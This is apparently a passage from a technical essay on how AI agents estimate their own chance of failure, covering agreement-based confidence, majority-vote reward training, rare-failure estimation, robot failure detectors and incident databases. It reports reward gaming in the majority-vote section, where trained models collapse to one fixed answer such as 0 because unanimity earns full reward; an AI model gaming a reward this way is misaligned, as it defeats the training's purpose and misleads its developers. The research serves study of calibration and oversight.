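ECE fell by more than half for every model, but three of the four became worse at ranking their answers. Two ended up with a worse Brier score than they would have got by always predicting the base rate. The targets had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.72, so the models learned to give more plausible numbers but lost much of the information about which answers were wrong.

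The researchers also trained Llama 3.2-3B with self-consistency over ten samples as the target, leaving everything else unchanged. ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.432, and AUROC fell below chance, to 0.443. They blame self-consistency's overconfidence, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the agreement scores had an ECE of only 0.093 before training. They had also chosen the training settings for the other target. Since Huang and colleagues got good results from a mixture of agreement and P(True), how a model learns from the label seems to matter as well as the label itself.

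### Learning from two answers per question

Measuring agreement precisely for every training question can take dozens of samples per question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) shows that two samples per question are enough if the developer pools many questions.

Suppose a model gives 100 of its answers a score of about 0.9, based on the probabilities of the words in them. The developer samples a second answer to each question, and 70 of the second answers match the first. A single match or mismatch is weak evidence about any one question, but the match rate across all 100 is an unbiased estimate of how often the model repeats answers with this score. The agent should therefore report 70% confidence in them. Zollo and colleagues extend this to all scores by fitting a curve that never falls as the score rises.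 In use, the agent answers once and takes its confidence from the curve.

They also tried replacing the word probabilities with a learned score, by training a small classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether a second answer would match the first. They tested nine open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and question answering, in 36 combinations of model and dataset.

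Averaged over these, ECE was 0.197 for raw word probabilities, 0.268 for stated confidence and 0.083 for the learned score. AUROC improved much less, from 0.655 for word probabilities to 0.685 for the learned score. Sampling 100 answers to each test question gave an AUROC of 0.836, so a model that predicts agreement from a single answer loses a lot of the information in repeated answers.

The next table shows how the ECE changed when the developer calibrated on one set of questions and tested on another. In the language tests, for example, the calibration questions might be in Romance languages and the test questions in languages such as Arabic or Russian.

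| Confidence from | Mathematics: same dataset | Mathematics: new dataset | Question answering: same dataset | Question answering: new dataset | Mathematics: new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw word probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Word probabilities, corrected by agreement | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Learned score, corrected by agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
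| 100 answers to each test question | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

The correction worked fairly well on new languages. On a new mathematics dataset, the learned score lost nearly all its benefit, and the corrected word probabilities were worse than the raw ones. On question answering, most of the benefit remained.

Even 100 samples left an ECE of 0.14 on question answering. Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough calibration questions, the reported confidence will match the true rate of agreement. Its error as an estimate of correctness is at most

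(error in estimating agreement) + (gap between agreement and correctness)

and more questions shrink only the error in estimating agreement. They acknowledge that a model trained this way may inherit any errors on which its samples consistently agree.

### Mistakes the model makes every time

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions many times each. It answers 700 correctly every time, gives the same wrong answer every time to 100, and is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the other 200. Its answers agree fully on 800 questions, and 700 of those are right, so its accuracy when they agree fully is 87.5%. A model trained to state its rate of agreement as its confidence would report 100% confidence on all 800, including the 100 it always gets wrong.

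Recalibration can lower the stated confidence from 100% to 87.5%, but the 100 wrong answers still have the same confidence as the 700 right ones, so no threshold separates them. If falling back is worth 0.8 on the scale used earlier, the agent acts in all 800 cases and makes 100 mistakes. If it is worth 0.9, the agent falls back in all 800 cases, including the 700 it would have got right. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they only confirm that the answers agree.

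The database agent could easily have this problem. If it assumes that the first address in a settings file is always the disposable one, it will pick that address eight times out of eight, whatever the file contains.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in newer models. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, dropped one whose answer is disputed, and sampled three more answers to each of the rest. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra answers. Sonnet 5 made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three.

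With so few errors, the true share of unanimous mistakes could be from about 14% to 79% for DeepSeek Flash and from 3% to 65% for Sonnet 5. Three extra samples are also a weak test of whether a model always repeats a given mistake. If it gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, three more samples will all repeat it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Agreement was also the weakest of the signals that Meyer and colleagues compared. Its AUROC was 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Sonnet 5, while the confidence the models stated with their answers scored 0.96 and 0.94. The difference is partly because agreement was measured over three samples, which allow only four possible scores. Zollo and colleagues used 100 samples and smaller models, and found that agreement did much better than stated confidence.

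A model can also be highly accurate on a single try yet give inconsistent answers when sampled repeatedly. Suppose it gets 97% of a set of easy questions right on a single try, but only 86% right every time when asked repeatedly. It can't always be wrong on more than the 3% it misses on a single try, so its answers must be sometimes right and sometimes wrong on at least 11% of the questions. Checking for agreement could catch many of these. On harder questions, the share it always gets wrong could be much higher.

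### What happens when agreement earns a reward

The methods described so far use agreement as a target for the model's confidence and mostly leave its answers unchanged. Several groups have gone further and rewarded answers that match the majority. They aim to improve accuracy without labels, since the most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At its best, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on unseen problems. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training on correct answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By then the model was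 writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B. After 846 training steps, the model answered 0 to two questions, one about how much sucrose to dissolve and the other about the top speed of a wheel. Its reasoning contained the right answer both times, but it earned full reward for answering 0 because all its samples agreed on that answer.

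The mathematics of a single problem explains why answers converge. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that if the majority answer has probability *p*, one update can raise it to at most

*p* × e<sup>1/β</sup> / (*p* × e<sup>1/β</sup> + 1 − *p*)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. In other words, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of up to e<sup>1/β</sup> each time. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the right one has 30%, and each update doubles the odds of the wrong one. Its probability rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%, while the right answer falls to 8%.

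Agreement then stops being a useful signal of doubt. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, suppose the model starts out right half the time on the 200 inconsistent ones. If training makes it consistently right on 100 of these and has it repeat the same wrong answer on each of the other 100, accuracy stays at 80%. But the samples now agree on all 1,000 questions, so AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.5.

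The same paper trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority reward. At first the model matched one trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every setting ended this way, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traced the decline to wrong majority answers. The accuracy of the majority answers fell before the model's performance did. Leaving the wrong ones out of training kept the model stable, but identifying them requires the correct answers, which the method was supposed to do without.

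Training on fewer problems can prevent collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable when it trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. In one test, the majority answers to its 32 training problems were almost all wrong, yet it still improved on other problems. This may be because the model learned those few answers without changing much else.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also found that collapse grows with the size of the training set, and that models that start out confident never collapse. It attributes collapse to a change in the model that training on many different problems pushes toward, because removing that shared change prevented collapse entirely. Learning to always answer 0 is plausibly one such change, while the effects of unrelated wrong answers might largely cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether this cancellation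 explains why training on majority votes can work as well as training on correct answers, and notes that researchers haven't settled when majority-vote training works.

A developer can also reward the model for keeping its answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how strong this incentive must be to stop the model from settling on one answer, using a simplified case with one problem. With ten possible answers and a constant pull towards giving each equally often, the model always settles on one answer if the pull's strength is below 0.1, and never does if it is above 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

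They also prove that a pull which treats all answers alike can't change their order. It can keep the right answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority, so the right answer is useful only if something else can pick it out. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B a bonus for rare answers, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 tries but fewer on a single try.

### The case for consistency

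Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency much more widely, because some faults are visible only when someone compares several answers. If a model changes its answer to a factual question because the user hints at a different opinion, each answer may look reasonable alone, but at least one is wrong. Saying how two answers should relate is also often easier than saying what the right answer is. In this example, the two answers should match, and a developer can train for that without knowing the fact.

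They accept that a model could satisfy such a rule in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend combining consistency training with ordinary helpfulness training or limiting how far the model can drift. For calibration, they concede that the model can't work out for itself whether its answers are correct, so this kind of consistency needs an outside source of truth.

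Their approach suggests a better test for the database agent than asking the same question eight times. The developer can swap the order of the two addresses in the settings file and ask again. An agent that always picks the first address will change its answer, which exposes a mistake that repetition would miss. But the developer has to think of the right variation, since swapping the order won't reveal an agent that always assumes the shorter address is the disposable one.

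Checking some unanimous answers against the truth also helps. In the example with 1,000 questions, a random check of 100 unanimous answers would find about 12 or 13 mistakes and put their accuracy between roughly 81% and 94%. This is enough to stop the agent from claiming certainty, but to find out which answers are wrong, it needs evidence from outside its own judgement, such as a count of the customers in the database it is about to wipe.

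## When failures are too rare to learn from

Recorded runs and overrides can teach an agent about failure only if some runs fail, and a good agent's runs rarely do. A developer can inject faults to fill the gap, but then the agent may learn to doubt the wrong things. Suppose the database agent now wipes a live database only once in 10,000 runs. The chance that a log of 10,000 runs contains no such failure is

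(1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.37

so more than a third of the time, the developer would have nothing to learn from.

### What a clean log proves

A log with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails. The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble future runs, and that the log records every failure.

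*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. It fell about once in 110,000 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester would have needed more than 300,000 attempts, more than the humanoid's entire training took.

Rare failures in language models can go unnoticed in the same way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

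### Why a model stops doubting

Learning which runs are likely to fail requires many examples of failure. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, collecting 100 failures takes a million runs on average. Models usually learn from small batches of examples, and with 100 runs per batch, 99% of the batches would contain no failure. Each of those batches lowers the model's predicted chance of failure.

The reward for getting the rare cases right is also tiny. A model that never doubts is right 99.99% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.0001, while a perfect predictor would score 0. Training can therefore produce a model that never doubts, like the bug detector that He and colleagues trained only on real bugs, which flagged nothing.

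A large model can also memorise the few failures it sees. If the log contains three wiped databases and all three belonged to Norwegian customers, a model can fit the data perfectly by doubting every update for a Norwegian customer. The developer could catch this by testing the model on other failures, but there are too few to keep any out of training.

When there are few failures to learn from, even a good result is hard to interpret. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors for a physical robot that were trained on at most 11 failures on one task and 14 on another. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.84, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 1.00, so its true performance could be anywhere from mediocre to perfect.

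Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing tasks that robots fail at. *SAFE* (2025) trained a failure detector for general-purpose robots on 30 successes and 30 failures from each real-world task, and dropped one simulated task because the robot succeeded 98% of the time. Frequent failures make detectors easier to compare, but a robot that people would trust to work alone should fail much less than half the time.

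### Balancing the data and correcting the result

The standard remedy for scarce failures is class balancing. The developer discards most of the successes, repeats the failures or gives each failure more weight, until failures count for half of the training data. This keeps the model from learning too little from failures. But repeating ten failures a thousand times adds no new information, so the model can still memorise them.

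Balancing also makes the model's predicted failure rate far too high. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and correctly passes 90% of successes. The table shows the results over 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

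The detector is equally good in every row. Its alarms become less trustworthy only because there are fewer failures to find.

A developer who knows the true base rate can correct the scores. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the correction is

true odds = odds from the score × (odds of failure in real use / odds of failure in the training data)

In balanced training data, where half the runs fail, a score of 0.9 means the odds of failure are 9 to 1. If only one run in 1,000 fails in real use, the base odds of failure fall from 1 to 1/999. The corrected odds for the same score are then 9/999, which is about a 0.9% chance of failure. This assumes that the score was calibrated on the balanced data and that the failures in that data resemble those in real use. Like other recalibration, the correction leaves AUROC unchanged.

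Asking can still be worthwhile when the chance of failure is only 0.9%. In the earlier example, where an error lost 30 hours of work and asking took 0.2 hours, the agent should ask whenever the chance of failure is above about 0.65%. After the correction, that threshold corresponds to a raw score of 0.87. An agent that treated the raw score as its chance of failure would ask whenever the score was above 0.0065, which could be almost always.

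Even with the correction, more than 99% of the questions would be unnecessary. The detector in the last row of the table raises 112 alarms for each real failure it catches. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts, so a developer who receives this many false alarms may well approve the action behind the real one too.

The same formula can correct for the opposite kind of filtering, as when Hathidara raised the share of successful WebShop steps from 7.2% to 35%. If an agent trained on that data predicts a 70% chance of success, the corrected chance is about 25%.

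The correction is only as accurate as the base rate it uses. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be one in 10,000 or one in a million. With balanced training data, a score of 0.9 would mean a chance of failure of about one in 1,100 at the first rate and one in 110,000 at the second.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues found a better source of failures in the agent's own training. An agent fails often while it is learning, and its developers usually have those attempts on record. The researchers trained a network to predict failure from an attempt's starting conditions and how far the agent's training had progressed, then used it to estimate where the finished agent would fail.

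To find a failure, the researchers drew a set of possible starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new sets until the agent failed. The table gives medians over five agents for each task.

| Simulated task | Attempts to find a failure at random | Attempts with the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
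| Keeping a humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

Estimating how often the agent fails is harder than finding one failure, because the tester has to sample every important kind of failure in the right proportion. The savings for estimation were smaller, at 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid.

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail under related conditions. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is the product of two numbers, one for how hard the starting conditions are and one for how weak the agent is. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, running it uncovers the hard conditions 1,000 times as fast. The predictor will typically overestimate the final agent's risk because it learned from weaker agents, but it can still rank the conditions correctly.

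A finished agent may fail in situations that resemble its training failures but aren't identical to them. For comparison, Uesato and colleagues reran finished humanoids from the exact conditions in which they had fallen during training. Finding a fall this way took a median of about 10,000 attempts, and for one of the five humanoids, none of the old conditions caused a fall. The agents had learned to handle many of the cases they had practised, but similar cases could still make them fall.

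For the database agent, this approach would work if early versions often confused unlabelled addresses and the final version still did so occasionally. But if early versions mostly failed by misspelling column names, the predictor would learn to doubt updates with long column names. Uesato and colleagues predicted failure only from the starting conditions, so their method could help an agent decide which tasks to hand over before it begins, but not whether to stop halfway.

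Some recent work collects failures from half-trained robots. In *WorldGuide*, Lin Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the results of a robot's actions. They argue that a model trained mostly on successes has a "success bias" and may predict something close to a successful grasp even when the robot closes its gripper just beside the object.

The failures came from two sources. Disturbing the simulator produced crude errors, such as knocked-over objects. Running partly trained versions of the robot's control model produced subtler ones, such as letting go of an object slightly too early. The data for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, included 2,000 successful and 2,000 failed runs. Each successful segment was paired with a similar-looking failure from the same task, so that the model learning to tell success from failure couldn't rely on irrelevant differences in the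 scene.

Robots trained with this model succeeded on 98.4% of LIBERO tasks, compared with 97.2% for an earlier system that learned only from expert demonstrations. But the model was used to improve the robots' actions and discarded before deployment, so these scores don't show whether data from half-trained robots can be used to train a finished robot when to ask for help.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

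Researchers use a related idea to measure rare failures of language models. They sample from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the copy fails in 100 of 500 runs, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of those failed runs. Each failure then counts as 1/2,000, and the estimated rate is

100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001

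or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have found nothing. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about this size from 500 samples, and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They used small open models and studied harmful answers, made-up facts and flattery, not agents' accidents.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the training of the altered copy. They measured this on simple events, such as whether certain words appear in the output. They used GPT-2 and Gemma-2, which are small, old models, because checking the estimates takes so many samples. If the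 altered copy fails more often overall but rarely fails in some of the ways the original does, the estimate will usually be too low.

Other methods sample only from the original model. Zixuan Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, devote more of the sampling budget to partial outputs that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into a series of more common stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six stages that each have a one-in-ten chance give a probability of one in a million.

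The latter paper also proposes proper scoring rules designed for rare events. The Brier score works poorly for these events, because forecasting a one-in-a-million chance for something that happens one time in 10,000 worsens the expected score by only about one hundred-millionth.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared in testing. They measured the probability of a bad output for each test input, however small, and extended the trend among the ten riskiest inputs. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 inputs have a failure probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10<sup>−6</sup>. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, which is 0.75 times its previous value. The method assumes that each further tenfold step multiplies it by 0.75 again, giving 4.5 for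 the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for dangerous information, using Claude models from 2024. For the riskiest input, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The largest deployments in these tests had about a thousand times as many inputs as the test set, and Jones and colleagues assumed that both contained the same kinds of input.

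These estimates can supply the base rate needed to correct a detector's scores. Measuring each input's failure probability might also give better training labels, because two settings files that have never caused a failure can still carry very different risks. The developer would need a safe copy of the database in which to sample the agent's commands.

### Detectors trained only on successes

A developer with no recorded failures can train a detector to recognise successful runs and raise an alarm when something looks unfamiliar. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for robot arms in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Their detector scores how unusual each moment of a run looks. They set the alarm threshold using a separate set of successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, say 5%, should trigger an alarm. This guarantee covers only false alarms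 under similar conditions and does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

With the best of several methods for scoring unfamiliarity in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly left unflagged, so guessing scores 50%.

The detectors did worse when conditions changed. When the physical robots had to fold a crumpled towel or wipe up a spill with a green towel instead of a white or gray one, most methods flagged most runs, including many successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Resetting the threshold with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but this requires the robot to succeed in those conditions first.

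To reduce such alarms, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also uncertain. FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to copy its outputs on successful runs. The second network copies poorly on scenes unlike those in its training runs, so a large copying error indicates an unfamiliar scene.

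Requiring both signs makes it easier to miss a failure that looks normal. When the database agent confuses two addresses, the settings file and the address both look normal and the agent may be quite sure of its choice, so neither sign would appear. A routine update for a new customer with Japanese table names might trigger both.

Unfamiliarity is also hard to measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Yucen Lily Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the internal features of an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks could reveal that pictures of dogs were new. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the classifier had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats. An agent that has never needed to distinguish live databases from disposable ones might have the same problem.

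As with Hathidara's agents, some of these detectors' apparent success comes from run length. *EgoOddball* (Zoe Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with a clock that uses only elapsed time and raises an alarm when a run has lasted unusually long. The last column of the table includes only runs still going at a quarter of the maximum length, where the clock would score 0.5.

| Task | FIPER's balanced accuracy | Clock's balanced accuracy | FIPER's, a quarter of the way in |
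|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.547 |
| Stacking | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| PushT (pushing a block into place) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.533 |
| Pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.669 |
| PushChair | 0.969 | 1.000 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks because failed runs last longer. It did not significantly beat FIPER on any task under a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, so FIPER does pick up a useful signal before time runs out, though the last column suggests that the signal is modest.

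Detectors that also learn from labelled failures can do better, though the share of the gain that carries over to new tasks varies. *ActProbe* (Bingjia Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors using only the first quarter of each run. The table shows each detector's AUROC averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
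| Xu and colleagues' best unfamiliarity score | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| One version of SAFE, trained on successes and failures | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| ActProbe, trained on successes and failures | 0.76 | 0.74 |

SAFE uses the robot model's internal features and lost most of its advantage on new tasks. ActProbe uses only the size of the planned movements, how much the plan keeps changing, the time elapsed and a description of the task. These signs of trouble may look similar across tasks. ActProbe also caught failures that FIPER's unfamiliarity score missed. But a robot that steadily does the wrong thing would show neither large corrections nor a changing plan.

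*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore treats erratic behaviour and lack of progress as separate kinds of failure, each with its own detector. It also points out that a guarantee on catching failures would require failed runs as well as successful ones. By the rule of three, a detector that catches all 30 failures in a test could still miss up to about 10% of failures in use. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the developer would need about 300 failures, and an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would take about three million runs to produce them.

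## When the failures that matter are missing from the data

Even fairly common failures can be missing from the training data. A failure has to pass several filters before it becomes a training example, and each filter can make the agent too confident or too doubtful.

| Filter | In the database example | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the failure | An update rounds some prices wrongly, and the run goes into the log as a success | Too confident |
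| Nobody reported it | The developer restores a backup and tells no one | Too confident |
| A person took over first | The developer corrects the address, and the run ends well | Too confident if the run counts as a success, too doubtful if every takeover counts as a failure |
| The agent had already declined the task | The agent hands over every update to the billing tables | Too doubtful if it could have done them, too confident if a developer assumes it would do as well on them as on the tasks it accepted |
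| The company withdrew the failing version | The logs disappear along with the version | Too confident if the next version has the same weakness |
| Cleaning removed the run | A script drops every run that ends in an error message | Too confident |

The losses compound with each filter. Suppose an obvious failure has a 90% chance of getting past each of the six filters, and a quiet one has a 50% chance. Then 53% of the obvious failures reach the training data, but only 1.6% of the quiet ones. If the two kinds are equally common before filtering, the training data contains 34 obvious failures for every quiet one.

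Cleaning the training data can remove a large share of the failures. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which trains agents to give their helper agents only the access they need, generated 4,413 runs, found errors in 1,542 and kept the other 2,871. Removing the failed runs makes sense when teaching an agent how to do the work, because it might copy the errors. But an agent that learned its success rate from the remaining runs would expect to succeed every time, even though only 65% of the original runs had passed. The discarded runs included 129 in which an agent had broken the rules on protected files, and these would have been useful examples for teaching an agent when to doubt itself.

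*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the failed installations and dead ends that an agent could learn to recover from. *VeriGraph* (2026) keeps a small share of runs with mistakes, but only if the agent went on to reach an acceptable answer. Because every mistake in those runs was followed by an acceptable answer, an agent trained on them might be too confident that it can fix its own mistakes.

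### Crashes that a driver prevented

Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from the cases that stayed in the record. It affects driving data because the drivers who record it usually brake or steer away before a dangerous moment becomes a crash, so most of the dangerous moments in the recordings end safely.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured the effect on world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would see if the car followed a given path. The researchers took 100 videos of real crashes and gave each model one frame and the path the car had actually taken. Starting half a second before impact, two existing models rarely generated a crash: Vista did so in only 9 of the 100 cases and GEM in only 12. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, they either made the car leave its given path, often by slowing or stopping, or kept the gap to the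 other vehicle from closing. In one case, a van crossing the car's path vanished from Vista's video.

A new model trained on both ordinary driving and accident videos generated a crash in 86 cases. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity, since its training and test videos came from the same collection. But it generated a crash in only 8% of uneventful clips from that collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, so it had not simply learned to produce a crash whenever it was given such footage.

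The lack of crashes in the data also led to worse decisions. The researchers drove a van towards a dummy pedestrian and used the models to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to braking in all 30 decisions, while Vista led to braking in 30% of them. Before the dummy moved, when driving on was correct, Vista led to that choice every time and the new model 90% of the time.

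About 40% of the new model's original training clips showed crashes, a far higher share than in real traffic. Adding the missing failures taught the model what a crash looks like, but its predictions would still need correcting for the real crash rate.

### Failures that teach little

Even when the data includes a failure, it may not show what the agent should have done instead. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a robot system that tries to work this out automatically. The system matches a moment in a failed run to a similar moment in a successful one. It uses the successful run to suggest other actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the most promising one as a training example. Across seven tasks, training that included these corrections raised the average success rate from 40% to 81%.

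The researchers sorted 37 failed runs by how far the robot had strayed when things first went wrong. In a near miss, the gripper was typically within about 3 cm of where it would have been in a successful run.

| Type of failure | Runs | Runs that gave usable corrections | Share of moments used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 14 | 14 | 55% |
| Larger error, still recoverable | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Unrecoverable | 8 | 3 | 18% |

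Most usable corrections came from failures close to success, because larger errors rarely resembled anything in the successful runs. The corrections from the three unrecoverable runs, about 7% of all training corrections, were probably worthless, because no action could still have finished the task.

The sample is small, and a method that didn't depend on similar successes might do better. But an agent trained this way gets most of its practice on minor mistakes. It could learn that trouble is usually fixable, and be too slow to ask for help when it isn't.

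### What incident databases leave out

Public incident databases could supply some of the serious failures missing from a company's own logs, but they leave incidents out too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that someone must first detect the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, record it and report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. A shocking chatbot reply that spreads online in English will probably get through these steps, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't.

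Their own case study shows how much the totals depend on who discloses what. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 cases came from three entries that each covered many people, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The jump is therefore weak evidence that chatbots had become more dangerous.

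Other papers using such collections report similar gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with company filings, warns that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers incidents involving children and expects slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, to be undercounted. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects users' posts about AI systems misbehaving and notes that confidentiality often prevents professional developers from sharing what they saw. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents get less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

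These are mostly informed judgements, because nobody knows how many AI incidents go unreported. Aviation has better data on how many collisions between aircraft and wildlife are reported. According to General Aviation News' *Wildlife strike reporting on the rise* (2015), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that 47% of strikes between 2009 and 2013 reached the national database, up from 42% in the previous five years.

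The share of reported strikes that caused damage also fell, from 18% in 1995 to 4% in 2024, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). At airports certificated for passenger service, reported strikes per flight have risen since 2000, while the rate of damaging strikes at low altitude has stayed about the same. More reporting of harmless strikes would produce this pattern, although the FAA also credits better wildlife control. An estimate of the danger of a strike from the 1995 reports would be more than four times as high as one from the 2024 reports.

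A model trained on AI incident reports could be misled in the same way. The reports would describe many wiped databases and few wrongly rounded prices, so the model would learn to doubt deletions much more than calculations, regardless of which goes wrong more often.

### Doubt that prevents its own correction

An agent's own decisions also determine which outcomes it can learn from. Selective labels are outcomes that are visible only when an earlier decision let the agent act. In the standard example, a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them.

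Suppose the database agent believes it would succeed on 50% of updates to billing tables, when it would actually succeed on 80%. Handing a task over is worth 0.7, so the agent always hands over. The log therefore never contains a billing update by the agent, so retraining on it gives no evidence against the 50% estimate. Over 1,000 such tasks, the agent scores 700 when it could have scored 800.

Now suppose the developer lets it act on a random 5% of these tasks. This gives 50 outcomes, of which about 40 should be successes. The standard error of the observed success rate is

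√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 percentage points, so the result will usually fall between 69% and 91%. That is enough to reject the old belief of 50%. If the agent then goes by the observed rate, it has about a 94% chance of correctly deciding to act. Had the old belief been right, the experiment would have cost 50 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 10, a tenth of what the mistake costs over 1,000 tasks. The developer has to choose the 50 tasks at random, because picking the easiest ones would make the agent look better than it is.

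Overconfidence is easier to correct than underconfidence. An agent that wrongly believes it succeeds 80% of the time will act and fail, and those failures will be evidence against its belief, as long as someone notices them.

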